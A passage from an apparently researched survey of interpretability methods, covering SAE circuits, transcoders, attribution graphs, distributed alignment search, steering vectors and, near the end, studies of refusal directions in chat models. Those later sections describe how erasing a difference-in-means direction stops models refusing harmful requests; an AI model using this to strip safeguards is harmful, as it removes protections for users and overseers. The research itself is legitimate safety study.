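Marks and colleagues built whole circuits from features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The teacher" it should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts, and record the strength of every feature and the value of every error term at each token position.
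2. Estimate how much the preference between the two verbs would change if each feature or error took its value from the other prompt.
3. Keep the features and errors whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between them in the same way, and keep the large ones.

The estimates come from integrated gradients with ten points, because plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

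Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance, measured from layer 2 onwards. A circuit built from "neurons" needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because a single error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms from the circuits severely damaged performance, more than removing those of the attention and MLP layers did.

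For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. It contained 86 features and error terms. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause "that the managers like" begins, and the model uses them to move the subject's grammatical number to the end of that clause. The algorithm is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends on parts of the model that the circuit leaves out.

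In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues tried to remove a gender bias from a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could not learn from the training data that it should ignore gender. Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that the classifier uses and sets to zero those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the circuit irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

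The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so an unbiased classifier's predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
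| Removing 55 neurons chosen with unbiased data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on unbiased data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on unbiased data, without using any such data. The researchers could not apply the same procedure to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even using unbiased data to choose neurons worked much less well than SHIFT.

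This is some of the best evidence that features can be useful units. However, the people judging the features had set up the experiment and knew that gender was the problem. Finding a bias that nobody expects would be harder. The model is also very small by current standards.

Marks and colleagues also ran the method on thousands of behaviours that an algorithm had found by grouping similar predictions. In one group, the model continued sequences, for example by predicting "4" after "A3 … A". This involved two mechanisms. Some features generally promote the next item in a sequence, while others detect the specific pattern in which "A" came before "3". A researcher who looked only at the model's predictions would probably have treated this as one behaviour.

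### Grading SAEs on a known circuit

It is hard to check whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right features are. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the indirect-object task, where part of the answer was already known. Earlier work had shown that three facts about a sentence matter to the circuit: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

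They made a reference dictionary by hand. The feature for a value, such as "the correct name is Mary", is the average activation on sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. To change "Mary" to "Alice", they subtracted the "Mary" vector from the activation and added the "Alice" vector. The model's prediction after such an edit agreed with its prediction after ordinary activation patching more than 80% of the time, so a good dictionary for this task exists. This figure excludes edits to the repeated name, which often made too little difference to test.

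They then compared it with SAEs trained either on the task's sentences or on general web text, using three tests:

- Reconstruction: does the model still do the task when reconstructions replace the real activations? SAEs trained on the task did noticeably worse than the reference dictionary, and SAEs trained on web text did worse again.
- Control: how many features must change to alter one fact? The reference dictionary swaps one feature for another. With up to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more.
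- Interpretation: do single features correspond to recognisable facts about the sentence? Many did in both kinds of SAE, and they fitted what Wang and colleagues had found about each head.

As a baseline for the control test, the researchers trained SAEs on the task's sentences but froze the feature directions at random values. These SAEs did about as well as the web-trained ones. Features that look meaningful can therefore work poorly for changing what the model does.

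The SAEs failed in two recurring ways. Head 10.0's query contains both names, and removing either changed the logit difference by about 0.5, but the SAEs learned many features for correct names and few for repeated ones. Makelov and colleagues suspected that the slightly larger vectors of the correct names crowded out the others. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into many features with no clear meaning. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might improve the results. Still, these failures mean that a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

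### Transcoders

SAEs describe activations but not the computation that turns one activation into the next. This is a particular problem for MLP layers. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of a feature before the layer on a feature after it varies from prompt to prompt. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated some later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would have done the same.

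Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

TC(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The training target is MLP(x), with the usual penalty on active features. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, which writes to it. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is then

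strength of i × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature has a strength of 2, the contribution is 1. For a connection through an attention head, the calculation also includes the head's matrices and its attention weight on that prompt.

Multiplying the token embeddings by a feature's encoder vector also shows which input tokens directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Eastern European surnames.

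Dunefsky and colleagues tested these tools by interpreting features without looking at the texts that activate them. They traced one layer 8 feature back to earlier features for semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The activating texts, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. In a separate blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so changing the training target did not make the features harder to understand.

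### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended this approach to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. A single feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers. In one comparison, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

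Replacing all the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, but the replacement model is still clearly a rough copy.

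To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the copy of the model by adding each MLP layer's error back in and holding the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it does not show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words in the prompt and error terms. The attribution graph shows these contributions as connections. A full graph can have millions of them, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

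The graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku had two main routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit through features that respond to a 6 and a 9 together. Reversing the sign of the features for the 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The experiment supports two separate routes but not a precise account of the arithmetic. If the 8 were the last digit of 9 + 9, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

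More systematic checks gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the corrected copy, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The interventions in the case studies also made the hypotheses easier to confirm, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, checked mainly the direction of the effects, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

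Ameisen and colleagues are frank about what the graphs miss:

- Attention. Because attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved but not why. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", it shows that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally", but not that the model looked there because "Aunt" preceded it. On a multiple-choice question, it traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text following "(B)", but does not show how the model knew that this option was correct.
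- Errors. On a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, almost everything at the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.
- Inactive features. A feature may matter because something suppressed it, but the graph shows only active ones. The researchers had to compare pairs of prompts to find such cases.
- Features that are too narrow. Twelve prompts all led Haiku to say "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

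The first limitation is especially serious for circuit analysis because the graph method would miss the query and key connections central to both the induction circuit and the indirect-object circuit, which researchers found by patching. Fixing the attention patterns makes attribution exact, but the method then can't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

### The greater-than circuit, studied three times

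The greater-than task allows a direct comparison between components and features. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They subtracted the total probability of the start year and earlier years from that of later years, and the difference averaged 81.7%.

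Path patching replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01". A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours nearly all years, which makes its contribution easy to detect. Head 9.1 and MLP layers 8 to 11 had the strongest direct effects. Working backwards from the MLP layers added six more heads, including 5.5 and 6.9, which also serve as induction heads in the indirect-object circuit.

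Logit attribution suggested what each part does. The heads attend to the start year, and the two whose outputs the paper shows in detail promote that year. MLP layers 9 and 10 promote the years after it, and layer 11 promotes roughly the next 50 years. The score was still 72.7% when everything outside the circuit received the "01" version of the sentence, but it fell to −36.6% when only the circuit received it.

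Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined MLP layer 10 with a transcoder. They kept only the features whose strength varied most between start years, set the rest to zero, and did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. The three most variable features respond to start years in particular ranges and promote the years that follow. The 24th feature promoted all years about equally, and including it sharply reduced performance. The transcoder never fully matched the original layer. Ranking by variation may have put neurons at a disadvantage, since a neuron can vary a great deal without affecting the answer.

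Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the newer cross-layer method to GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and picked out the features with the strongest connections to the likely answers. To calculate a feature's logit attribution, it summed everything the feature writes to all later layers and took the dot product of that sum with each year's unembedding vector. It repeated this for about 100 start years.

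| Feature | Start years on which it acts | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear dependence | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, the reverse of the task |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The two approaches give the same broad picture. Information flows from the start year to the end of the sentence, where many of the most influential features, often in late layers, promote larger numbers. But the neurons Hanna and colleagues studied adjust their cut-off to the start year, while Goodfire's top-ranked feature barely does, so it would promote 62 even when the start year is 1790. Other features work only for a narrow range of start years, so they look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

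Goodfire also found features with no counterpart in the original study. One of them promotes even years after odd ones and is also active on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompt. Goodfire selected features using 1711 alone, which favours features that suit that year, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also warns that logit attribution is applied to each feature in isolation and may not transfer neatly to features that write to several layers. Without patching experiments on the features, it is hard to tell whether the lookup-like pattern comes from GPT-2 or from the transcoder.

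### Features or neurons?

By 2025, SAEs had also produced disappointing results on practical tasks. They did no better than single neurons at locating variables in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that supervised methods often outperform SAEs. Makelov and colleagues similarly found that averages over labelled sentences beat learned features. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations doesn't reward it for separating the concepts that a particular task needs. These results matter less where suitable labels don't exist, as in the SHIFT experiment.

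The 2026 paper questions whether circuits need SAEs at all. It argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues' 1,500 "neurons" were individual entries of the layers' output vectors. The paper uses what "neuron" usually means, the numbers between an MLP layer's two main stages of multiplication. The model applies a nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately, which makes training more likely to give each one a meaning of its own. It doesn't apply such a function to the individual entries of the output vector.

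On the same subject-verb tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. Features still had a slight advantage with integrated gradients, but it disappeared with RelP, which assigns credit to each neuron using a linear approximation of the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons nearly reproduced the full model's behaviour, and removing them nearly eliminated it. The results held without a matched second prompt for comparison. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and extra training.

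The researchers repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP found 257 influential neurons. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying the strengths of a group's neurons by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 such questions tested, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

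This is strong evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but weaker evidence that people can understand them. The researchers selected 23 of 257 neurons based on whether they had clear descriptions, and excluded 12 others by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP also fixes the attention patterns, so, like attribution graphs, it doesn't capture how the model computes them.

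In earlier results from Ameisen and colleagues, features from both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on their measures, including automated interpretability scores. According to the neuron paper, however, they tested only neurons above an activation threshold, setting the rest to zero, and never compared neurons and features by swapping one for the other in the same tracing method. Ameisen and colleagues say that plain neurons can still give useful insights with their method.

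Neurons now seem at least as good a starting point as SAE features for finding a small set of units that controls a known behaviour, and they require much less compute. The argument for features depends more on whether people can interpret them, as SHIFT requires. The neurons that failed in the SHIFT experiment were again entries of output vectors, so repeating it with true MLP neurons would be a fairer test.

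## How are the methods applied to single directions, such as the refusal direction?

Patching a component's whole output changes everything the component passes on, such as both signals from the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers can be more selective by changing an activation along only one direction. SAEs supply many such directions, but researchers who already have a concept in mind can search for its direction.

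### Patching along one direction

Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a and b be a component's activations on prompts A and B. The dot product a · v measures how far a extends along v. To patch from A into B along v, researchers give b the dot product that a has:

patched activation = b + (a · v − b · v) v

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a is (3, 4) and b is (4, −3). The dot products of a and b with v are 5 and 0, so the patched activation is (4, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1). Its dot product with v is now 5, the same as for a. Its dot product with the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is also 5, the same as for b, so the patch has changed nothing else. Researchers can patch a subspace in the same way, by patching several perpendicular directions that span it at once.

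The calculation is easy once v is known. The difficulty is finding a direction that the model really uses for the concept.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to patch. They explain the idea with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Rounded to two decimals, it computes

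h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is positive. A natural hypothesis is that the neuron h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. If so, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26 and the answer is still "false".

The network does store the inputs separately, but along axes rotated by 20° from the neurons. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° gives exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives an output of 0.08, which means "true". Patching single neurons would have led a researcher to reject a correct hypothesis.

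In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second, and chooses a location in the model and a number of dimensions.
2. The model runs on two inputs. DAS rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, and rotates the result back.
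3. DAS compares the model's output with the output the algorithm would give if its variable had been swapped in the same way.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch over many pairs of inputs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many dimensions to use.

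Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The right answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C). They hypothesized that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. DAS found a subspace in the first layer with an accuracy of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%.

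Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which variable a subspace represents. In the task where BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers found a subspace that behaved exactly like the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". But they could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. BERT had apparently stored the two words there but not yet computed their relation. The same check on the network that compares pairs gave results near chance, so that network does seem to represent the relation itself.

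DAS optimises a direction for its effect on the output, so it may find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not make networks with small hidden layers follow the algorithm, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input.

### A direction that passes the test without being used

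*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can happen in trained models too. A patch along a direction works only if the two prompts' activations differ along that direction and changing the activations along it affects the output. These two properties can come from unrelated sources.

Consider an activation with two entries. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component reads it, so it is causally disconnected. The second is dormant: it is 0 on both prompts, but the model would output twice its value if it ever changed. The model therefore outputs 0 on both prompts. Now add the two directions and scale the sum to length 1, which gives v = (0.71, 0.71). The dot products with v are 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B, a difference of 1.41. Patching from A into B gives

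(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

and the output jumps to 2.

| What the patch copies from A into B | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant direction | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Their sum | (0, 1) | 2 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The prompts differ only in the disconnected entry, but a patch along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions moves half of that difference into the dormant entry. Copying the whole activation has no effect, which is a warning that something is wrong with the patch along the sum.

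The effect can also look exactly like that of a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues use a network whose three hidden entries are (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second entry plus the third, so it equals x. The third entry carries the signal, and patching it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching instead along the direction (1, 1, 0), the sum of the first two entries, changes the hidden entries from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

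MLP layers have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied MLP layer 8 on the indirect-object task. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names among the layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed on new sentences. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

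| What the patch changes | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row counts only what the three name movers' queries can read. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the correct answer. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the patch's success is little evidence of what the layer learned.

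The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The researchers also calculated, without DAS, the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find genuine directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend using it on the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token, and checking how other components write and read the direction.

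Their analysis also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at so many layers. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing the MLP activation along a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost disappeared. An edit can apparently activate a dormant pathway through a layer whether or not the layer stores the fact.

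### The reply from the method's defenders

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the network with three entries, both sides agree that the third entry carries the signal, but the output reads the direction (0, 2, 1), not (0, 0, 1). Keeping only the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output reads leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect.

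The example is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching, and with this step the result is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but it doesn't when the patch is recalculated with the rescaled vector. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output of this network depends on only one direction. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test can tell the two kinds of direction apart.

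Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations vary with the input in many directions, including some that later components ignore, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to avoid those directions. In their view, a dormant pathway that a patch can activate is a real property of the network and shouldn't be called an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They accept that MLP layer 8 might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and that patching one direction might separate them. They consider this unlikely, because the same reasoning would apply to almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, and even to a layer with random weights.

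The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. The patch in MLP layer 8 removed 46.7% of the logit difference but switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of one of two names from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a single component that accounts for half of the logit difference matters.

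Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism is of a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer. This criticism doesn't affect the indirect-object results, which came from new names and sentence templates. On that task the two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues' directions were about 70% accurate in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% accurate among the MLP neurons.

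### Difference-in-means directions and function vectors

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract averages:

r = average activation on prompts with the concept − average activation on prompts without it

Suppose two prompts with the concept give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two without it give (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, r, is (4, 0). The second entry varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels.

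This difference-in-means direction needs no training. Because it isn't optimised to affect the output, it is less likely to work through a dormant route, but it may also have no effect. It also includes every other average difference between the two sets of prompts. If those with the concept were also longer, for example, the direction would partly represent length. Researchers therefore test the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

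Function vectors and task vectors apply similar ideas to tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. To build a function vector, researchers first average each attention head's output over prompts with ten examples. They then use activation patching to choose the best heads. They patch one head's average output at a time into the model as it runs on prompts with uninformative examples, and measure how far this restores the right answer. They sum the best heads' averages to get the function vector, and add it to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples into one without.

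The original studies covered only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks involving antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared the accuracy each vector produced at its best layer with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

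| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The settings in the second row include the number of heads and the strength of the vector. These figures are the best results for each model and task, so they are optimistic.

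Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few heads carry most of the information about a task. The assumption held fairly well for antonyms, facts and translation into English, but translation from English usually needed more heads. When Mistral-7B named the capitals of countries, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures but found no feature that explained why some responded so much better than others. Success in one or two models is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work in another.

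Results can also vary within a model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which steering helped on average but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. Some behaviours did not respond to steering at all.

### From refusal heads to a refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal mechanisms*, a post that Arditi and Obeso published in December 2023, describes an early attempt to find out how Llama-2-7b-chat does this. Activation patching was their main tool. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests with identical wording except for the object, which was either something dangerous or something like a pie or a teddy bear. They measured refusal with a logit difference:

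refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

They then copied activations from harmful requests into runs on harmless ones. As expected, patching the residual stream had a strong effect at the object of the request in early layers and at the final token in late layers. More surprisingly, it also had an effect in early to middle layers at a formatting token with no obvious connection to the request. When they patched that token, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still identified the request as being about a pie. This suggested that the model represents the task separately from whether the task is harmful.

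The researchers patched individual heads and traced most of this signal to six of them. Patching all six together made the model refuse harmless requests, although the refusals became explicit only when the researchers doubled the heads' contributions. But the model still strongly refused a harmful request when they ablated the six heads or gave them their values from a harmless request. Arditi concluded in a comment on the post that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

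For each of the six heads, the researchers then subtracted its average output on harmless requests from its average output on harmful ones. The six differences were similar, so the researchers averaged them into a single refusal direction. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests.

Activation patching found the heads that the first version of the refusal direction came from. The post reports no logit attribution, and it mentions edge attribution patching only as a possible next step towards a more detailed circuit.

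Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean residual-stream activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse even harmless instructions (a test of sufficiency), and erasing it prevented them from refusing harmful ones (a test of necessity).

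The refusal direction passed the necessity test that the six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat failed. One plausible explanation is that several groups of heads can each trigger refusal by writing to the same direction, as in an OR circuit. Neutralising one group would leave the others able to trigger refusal, but removing the shared direction would block them all.

This finding is about how models represent refusal. It is far from a complete circuit, because it doesn't identify the components that recognise a harmful request or those that turn the direction into the words of a refusal. The two tests also don't show that the direction is unique, because another direction might pass them too.

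### More than one direction

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later studies that found more structure than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found multiple independent directions that can mediate refusal and form what they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of its basic directions with positive weights. For example, if r₁ and r₂ are basic directions, the cone also contains r₁ + r₂ and 3r₁ + r₂. A difference in means gives only one direction, so it can't reveal this structure.

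Other work separates recognising harm from refusing. The original contrast mixes the two, because the harmful requests were generally also the ones the models refused. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that directions related to harmfulness may already be present in earlier layers, at the last token of the user's request. Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing. The 2023 post had proposed a similar sequence, in which the model first determines whether a request is harmful and later layers use the result to compose the answer.

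Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the requests concerned crime or hate speech. Others were incomplete, impossible to answer, beyond the model's abilities or based on the idea that the model is human. One category was harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though some were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content rules formed one cluster, and those for missing information and missing abilities formed another.

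Yet the directions had similar effects when the researchers used them for steering. They tested each one on 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model declined half of each group. For four of the 11 directions, the table shows the percentage of requests declined in the first group, then in the second.

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
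|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests with no determinate answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Steering with these directions made the models refuse more requests from both groups, without making them better at telling the two apart. The direction from incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Some of the similarity between directions is unavoidable at these steering strengths, because any two that make a model refuse nearly everything must produce nearly equal refusal rates. However, the researchers also tried weaker steering and report the same trade-off.

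The form of the refusal did differ. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not a person, while the one from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Directions from safety datasets led to answers about harm or illegality. A score that records only whether the model refused does not capture these differences.

The test of necessity gave less uniform results than steering. A direction from one category usually accounted for only a small part of the refusals across all categories, so the models seem to have several components of refusal, even if steering along any one of them is enough to produce refusal.

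Joad and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma and Llama to see what the directions had in common. For each category, they looked for features that were active more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features had about the same effect as steering with the original directions, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. A small core of features recurred across categories, and many others appeared in only one or a few. The core features mostly seemed to represent harmful requests and prohibited content, while the rarer ones matched particular topics or styles of refusal. This would explain how directions can point different ways and still have similar effects, since each combines the shared core with features of its own.

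The labels of these features are less certain than their effects. The researchers used a language model to write the labels, and it labeled several shared features as being about harm on one dataset and about the model's abilities on another. The analysis also covers only the token just before the response begins, so it could easily miss the earlier representation of harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues describe.

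Other SAE studies that Joad and colleagues cite support this view. Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found features in Phi-3 that could steer refusal. Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. Such features, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, would be easy to miss in an ordinary run.

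## Did the methods outlast the circuits they found?

Researchers used activation patching to find six refusal heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, and those heads led them to a refusal direction. By the following year they could compute such a direction in 13 models without looking for the heads. This fits the broader claim that the methods for finding circuits have mattered more than any circuit found with them.

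### The case for the methods

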